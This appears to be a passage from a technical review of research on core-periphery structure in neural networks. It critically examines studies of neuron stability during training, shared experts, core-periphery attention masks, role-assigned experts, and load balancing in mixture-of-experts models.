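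Wang, Li and colleagues write that nearly half (49%) of positive updates keep reinforcing the same neurons, but their formula selects the neurons with the largest gains afresh at each checkpoint, so these could be different neurons each time. A positive update is growth in the size of a neuron's score since the previous checkpoint. A neuron whose score swung up and down would therefore count as a gainer on each upswing. Because the measure ignores the score's sign, it would also count a neuron that worked increasingly against the right answer.

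### Why a persistent core need not make a model fragile

OLMoE had the more stable core, but it lost about a third of its correct answers when that core was removed, while OLMo lost nearly all of its correct answers. A core is stable if the same neurons stay in it over time, but the damage from removing it depends on what the other neurons can do at that point.

A core can persist through training without the network depending on it much. In one hypothetical network, the same ten neurons have the largest individual effects at every checkpoint, but together they raise the log-probability of the right answer by only 1, while the rest raise it by 4. In another, the top ten are new at each checkpoint but raise it by 4, while the rest add only 1. The first network has a persistent core that it can mostly do without, while the second has no persistent core but fails without its current top ten.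 OLMoE seems closer to the first and OLMo to the second, although OLMoE still loses a substantial share of its answers, a third, without its core.

The result for attention heads is stronger than it looks, because ten heads are 4% of those in OLMoE and only 1% of those in OLMo, the dense model. But the team reports no ablation of random neurons or heads, so OLMo may just be more sensitive to any damage.

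The team attributes the differences to sparse routing, which is hard to establish from one pair of models that differ in other ways too. OLMo has 32 layers and OLMoE has 16. OLMoE's training data included more code and mathematics, and it trained for twice as long, on 5 trillion tokens instead of 2.5 trillion. (Training length matters less for the overlaps in the table, which stop at 600,000 steps, when both models had processed the same number of tokens.)

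The narrow choice of task is a bigger problem for testing the core-periphery hypothesis. The team ranked neurons on all 12 kinds of fact together and did not report whether the same neurons ranked highest for each kind, so a neuron that helped only with capital cities could stay in the top 1% throughout training. The study is evidence that some neurons remain important over time, but not that they are reused across tasks.

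### Do the neurons settle early?

Wang, Li and colleagues also added up importance by layer. In OLMoE, the distribution of importance across layers barely changed between 10,000 and 600,000 steps. The average correlation between checkpoints was 0.97, compared with 0.54 in OLMo. They conclude that the MoE model's distribution stabilises within 100,000 steps, about 8% of its training.

Zhou and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about the same model. They ranked the neurons in each layer by the size of their contributions, as in their comparison of domains, and correlated the rankings from one checkpoint to the next. They did the same for whole experts, ranking each expert by the sum of its neurons' scores.

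| Rank correlation during pre-training | OLMoE | OpenMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons, adjacent checkpoints (median) | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Experts, adjacent checkpoints (median) | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Neurons, first and last checkpoints | 0.34 | 0.45 |

Each step changes the neuron rankings only slightly, but the changes add up, and the final ranking is fairly weakly related to the first. Experts are more stable, partly because each expert in OLMoE has 1,024 neurons, so when some gain importance while others lose it, the total hardly changes.

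In a further test, the team selected 240 intervals in OLMoE in which at most 5% of the routing load moved between experts but the neuron rankings correlated below 0.90. On new text, 209 of these intervals met both conditions again. The neurons that matter inside an expert can therefore change while the routing stays almost the same.

The two sets of measurements are compatible. Wang, Li and colleagues call the neurons stable because they change less than those of a dense model. Zhou and colleagues, who did not study a dense model, call them unstable because they change more than experts. Both find that large parts of the network settle before their individual neurons. The claim of early locking-in holds for OLMoE's layers but not for its neurons, as the first study's own overlaps show.

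After pre-training, the rankings changed most during supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to follow instructions from examples. The neuron correlation between before and after this step was 0.97 in OLMoE and 0.85 in Instella, another open MoE model. The rankings barely changed in later stages.

Specialised neurons appear very early. After 20 billion tokens, the top neurons for two samples from the same domain already overlapped far more than those for samples from different domains. The synergistic attention heads in Pythia-1B emerged gradually, but nobody has traced the neurons that all domains share in a finished model back through its checkpoints to find out when a shared core forms.

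### Giving a model a core by design

Developers can also build a core into a network instead of relying on one to form during training. The best-known attempt is the shared expert, which DeepSeek popularised with DeepSeekMoE in 2024. Without a shared expert, each routed expert has to learn its own copy of any knowledge they all need, such as basic grammar. A shared expert can hold that knowledge once, which *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes as a way to reduce redundancy among the routed experts. The paper argues that this can work even if the common part is no simpler than the rest, as long as the shared expert is better suited to learning it than the routed experts are.

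Models trained this way come to depend on their shared experts. *Rethinking Routing Exploration in Modern Mixture-of-Experts* tested a model with two shared experts by removing experts after 20%, 50% and 100% of pre-training. Each time, removing a shared expert raised perplexity much more than removing a routed one. Some of that gap is inevitable, because a shared expert runs on every token and a routed one runs on only a fraction.

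The designed core also has a drawback. It dominated the layer's output in these models, so the choice of routed experts mattered less. The paper argues that the router therefore tends to explore fewer alternatives.

Experiments that train models with and without shared experts mostly find that sharing helps slightly. *MoE-ViE* (2026) kept the total number of experts in an image model at 32 and varied how many were shared. Average accuracy on image classification was 62.1% with no shared experts, 63.2% with one, 63.0% with two and 62.5% with four. *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM* (2025) trained small MoE layers to imitate one layer of a dense model. The error was 23% lower with half of a budget of 256 neurons in a shared expert than with none. *Chain-of-Experts* (2025) trained language models on mathematics problems and found that shared experts improved results on a test of physical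 common sense but made little or no difference on two other tests.

Shared experts are not essential for a good model, since Qwen3-30B-A3B has none, but the newer Qwen3.5 models and Command A+ each have one.

A shared expert can also appear without anyone designing it. *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (2025) replaced layers of dense models with collections of experts trained to reproduce the layers' output. By default, one expert ended up processing every token while the others specialised. Changing the training method removed this dominant expert with very little loss of accuracy. This is rare direct evidence that a core can form by itself and that a network can learn to do without it, but it concerns single layers, and a whole language model might behave differently.

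### Networks wired on the core-periphery principle

Other designs take their structure from network science. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and normally lets every patch exchange information with every other through attention. In *Core-Periphery Principle Guided Redesign of Self-Attention in Transformers*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) restricted these exchanges to a graph in which core nodes have many links and peripheral nodes have few. They fine-tuned a trained model, ViT-S, with 190 kinds of graph, using five random versions of each. The baseline was the same model fine-tuned with full attention.

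| Dataset | Full attention | Best core-periphery graph | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| INbreast (breast X-rays) | 89.91% | 90.69% | 0.78 |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.50% | 98.97% | 0.47 |
| CIFAR-100 | 91.10% | 91.45% | 0.35 |
| TinyImageNet | 87.36% | 87.84% | 0.48 |

The gains are small, and the paper compares the best of 190 options with a single baseline, which favours the new design. For each dataset, it lists only 5 to 12 kinds of graph that beat full attention. On INbreast, the gain is less than one image out of the 100 in the validation set.

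The best-performing graphs also have very large cores. The best one for TinyImageNet has 170 core nodes out of 180 and keeps 96% of the possible links, so it is closer to full attention with a few links missing than to a small core with a large periphery. The nodes represent parts of the image, not units of the network.

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Core-Periphery Principle Guided State Space Model for Functional Connectome Classification*, applied the principle to diagnosis from brain scans. Their network combines layers of eight experts with a state-space model, an alternative to attention whose computation grows more slowly with input length. A mask keeps a link between two nodes only if at least one of them belongs to the core, which is Borgatti and Everett's ideal pattern.

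For autism, the model scored 82.4 on AUROC, a measure of how well it separates patients from others (50 is guessing and 100 is perfect). The best of nine earlier methods scored 79.6. For mild cognitive impairment, which often precedes Alzheimer's disease, the model scored 80.7 and the best earlier method scored 74.5.

Most of the architecture differs from the earlier methods, so those gains cannot all come from the core-periphery structure. Removing only the mask lowered AUROC on the autism dataset from 82.4 to 79.9 and accuracy from 76.9% to 75.9%. AUROC had a standard deviation of 2 to 3 points over ten runs, so the mask probably helps a little. The team set the core to 20% of the nodes for one dataset and 80% for the other, which suggests that core size is a setting to tune more than a general principle. As in the vision model, the mask acts on the data. Its nodes appear to be brain regions,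 so none of the eight experts is a core.

### Teaching experts their roles

A third approach specifies what each part of the network should do. In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025) made four copies of every layer of a trained dense model and assigned them to language, logic, social reasoning and world knowledge. These roles correspond to four networks in the human brain. In each layer, a router sends each token to one copy, so the computation per token stays about the same even though the layers have four times as many parameters.

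The team first trained the experts on 3,055 worked solutions in which another language model had labelled each sentence with one of the four roles. They then trained only the router on the same examples, and finally trained the whole model on 939,000 ordinary instructions without labels. The roles from the first two stages largely remained after the third.

A core formed even though the method did not require one. Nearly all tokens went to the language expert in the early layers and to the expert for their subject in later ones. Removing the logic expert sharply lowered mathematics scores, while removing the social expert slightly raised them. Removing the language expert greatly lowered scores on most tests. These results are close to the hypothesis's prediction that the network needs its core and has a specialised periphery, although the team had to train the experts to specialise.

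To test whether the roles improved performance, the team trained two baselines on the same data. One was the original dense model, and the other had four copies of each layer but no assigned roles. The table shows the paper's results averaged over eight tests.

| Starting model | Dense | Four copies, no roles | Four copies with roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 31.6% | 31.7% | 30.7% |
| SmolLM2-360M | 38.5% | 39.0% | 38.7% |
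| Llama-3.2-1B | 41.5% | 38.8% | 40.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 53.4% | 51.1% | 52.2% |

In the Llama models, assigning roles recovered about half of the performance lost by splitting the layers, but the dense models still did better. In the smaller SmolLM2 models, the roles did not help on average. After further training on human preferences, however, Llama-3.2-1B with roles beat the dense version by 1.4 points on a four-test average. AlKhamissi and colleagues emphasise that the model is easier to interpret and steer, and their results support that more clearly than any gain in ability.

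Whether the method works also depends on which parts of the model the team copies. With separate feed-forward blocks but shared attention, the usual MoE design, the intended roles did not develop in the larger models, including Llama-3.2-3B.

### Does load balancing suppress a natural core?

Wang, Xu and colleagues have some basis for suggesting that load balancing works against a natural core. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, points out that balancing is meant both to keep the router from neglecting most experts and to spread the work evenly over the hardware. A model may learn best by using some experts more than others, in a way the hardware cannot handle efficiently.

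The most thorough training experiment on balancing comes from Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026), in *MoE Routing Testbed*. They trained small models on Wikipedia articles in eight languages with different scripts. Each model had 32 experts and selected four per token, so every language could have four experts of its own. For each expert $i$, let $f_i$ be the share of tokens it receives and $f_i^d$ the part of that share from language $d$. The measure of specialisation is

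$$\text{purity} = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{i=1}^{E} \frac{\max_d f_i^d}{f_i}.$$

An expert that receives only Thai tokens contributes 1 to the average, and one that receives tokens equally from all eight languages contributes 1/8. The team leaves out tokens that occur in every language, such as digits and punctuation.

Across 98 set-ups, the scope of balancing, meaning how much text has to be balanced at once, mattered, while the method made little difference. Balancing within one Korean article pushes its tokens across all 32 experts, which prevents specialisation. When balancing covers a batch of 64 sequences in eight languages, each language can have four experts of its own and expert use can still be perfectly even. Models balanced at wide scope had even use, high purity and the lowest loss.

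The finding held in a model with 9.6 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens of ordinary data. Balancing over 64 sequences instead of 4 reduced the loss while still using the experts about equally, with the largest improvements on specialised text such as mathematics. *EMO* (2026) reports the same problem in a model that restricts each document to a limited pool of experts. Local balancing made training unstable, and balancing over many documents largely removed the problem.

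A badly applied balancing loss harms specialists. Computing the loss over more text helps them, but it doesn't reduce the penalty on a core. With 4 of 32 experts selected for each token, even use means that each expert serves 12.5% of tokens. An expert that served every token would have eight times that share, however much text the balancing loss covered. If a natural core made models better, relaxing the penalty should lower the model's own loss even when the balancing loss covers the most text. In the testbed, the best results instead came with even use.

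However, the testbed is not a fair test of the committee hypothesis, because eight languages with different scripts and equal amounts of text leave little common work for a core. One result hints that such work matters. When Falke and colleagues forced all tokens to use the experts for their own language, the loss was worse than with ordinary learned routing. It was lowest when they forced only the most distinctive half of the tokens and let the router choose for the rest. Common tokens evidently benefit from more freedom, but the paper does not report whether they gathered in the same few experts.

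*Provably Learning Mixtures of Linear Experts* (2026) offers some support for the worry about uniform use. In small models built from linear experts, mild balancing brought more experts into use without making training succeed more often. Stronger balancing made training fail more often, even when the data came from equally common sources. With such data, the failures can't be due to suppressing a core, because the data had none.

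A direct test would be to train the same language model with several strengths of balancing at wide scope, with and without a shared expert at each strength. Developers normally exempt shared experts from balancing, so a shared expert could do the common work however strong the balancing is. If Wang, Xu and colleagues are right, weaker balancing should improve the model without a shared expert and make less difference to the model with this built-in core.
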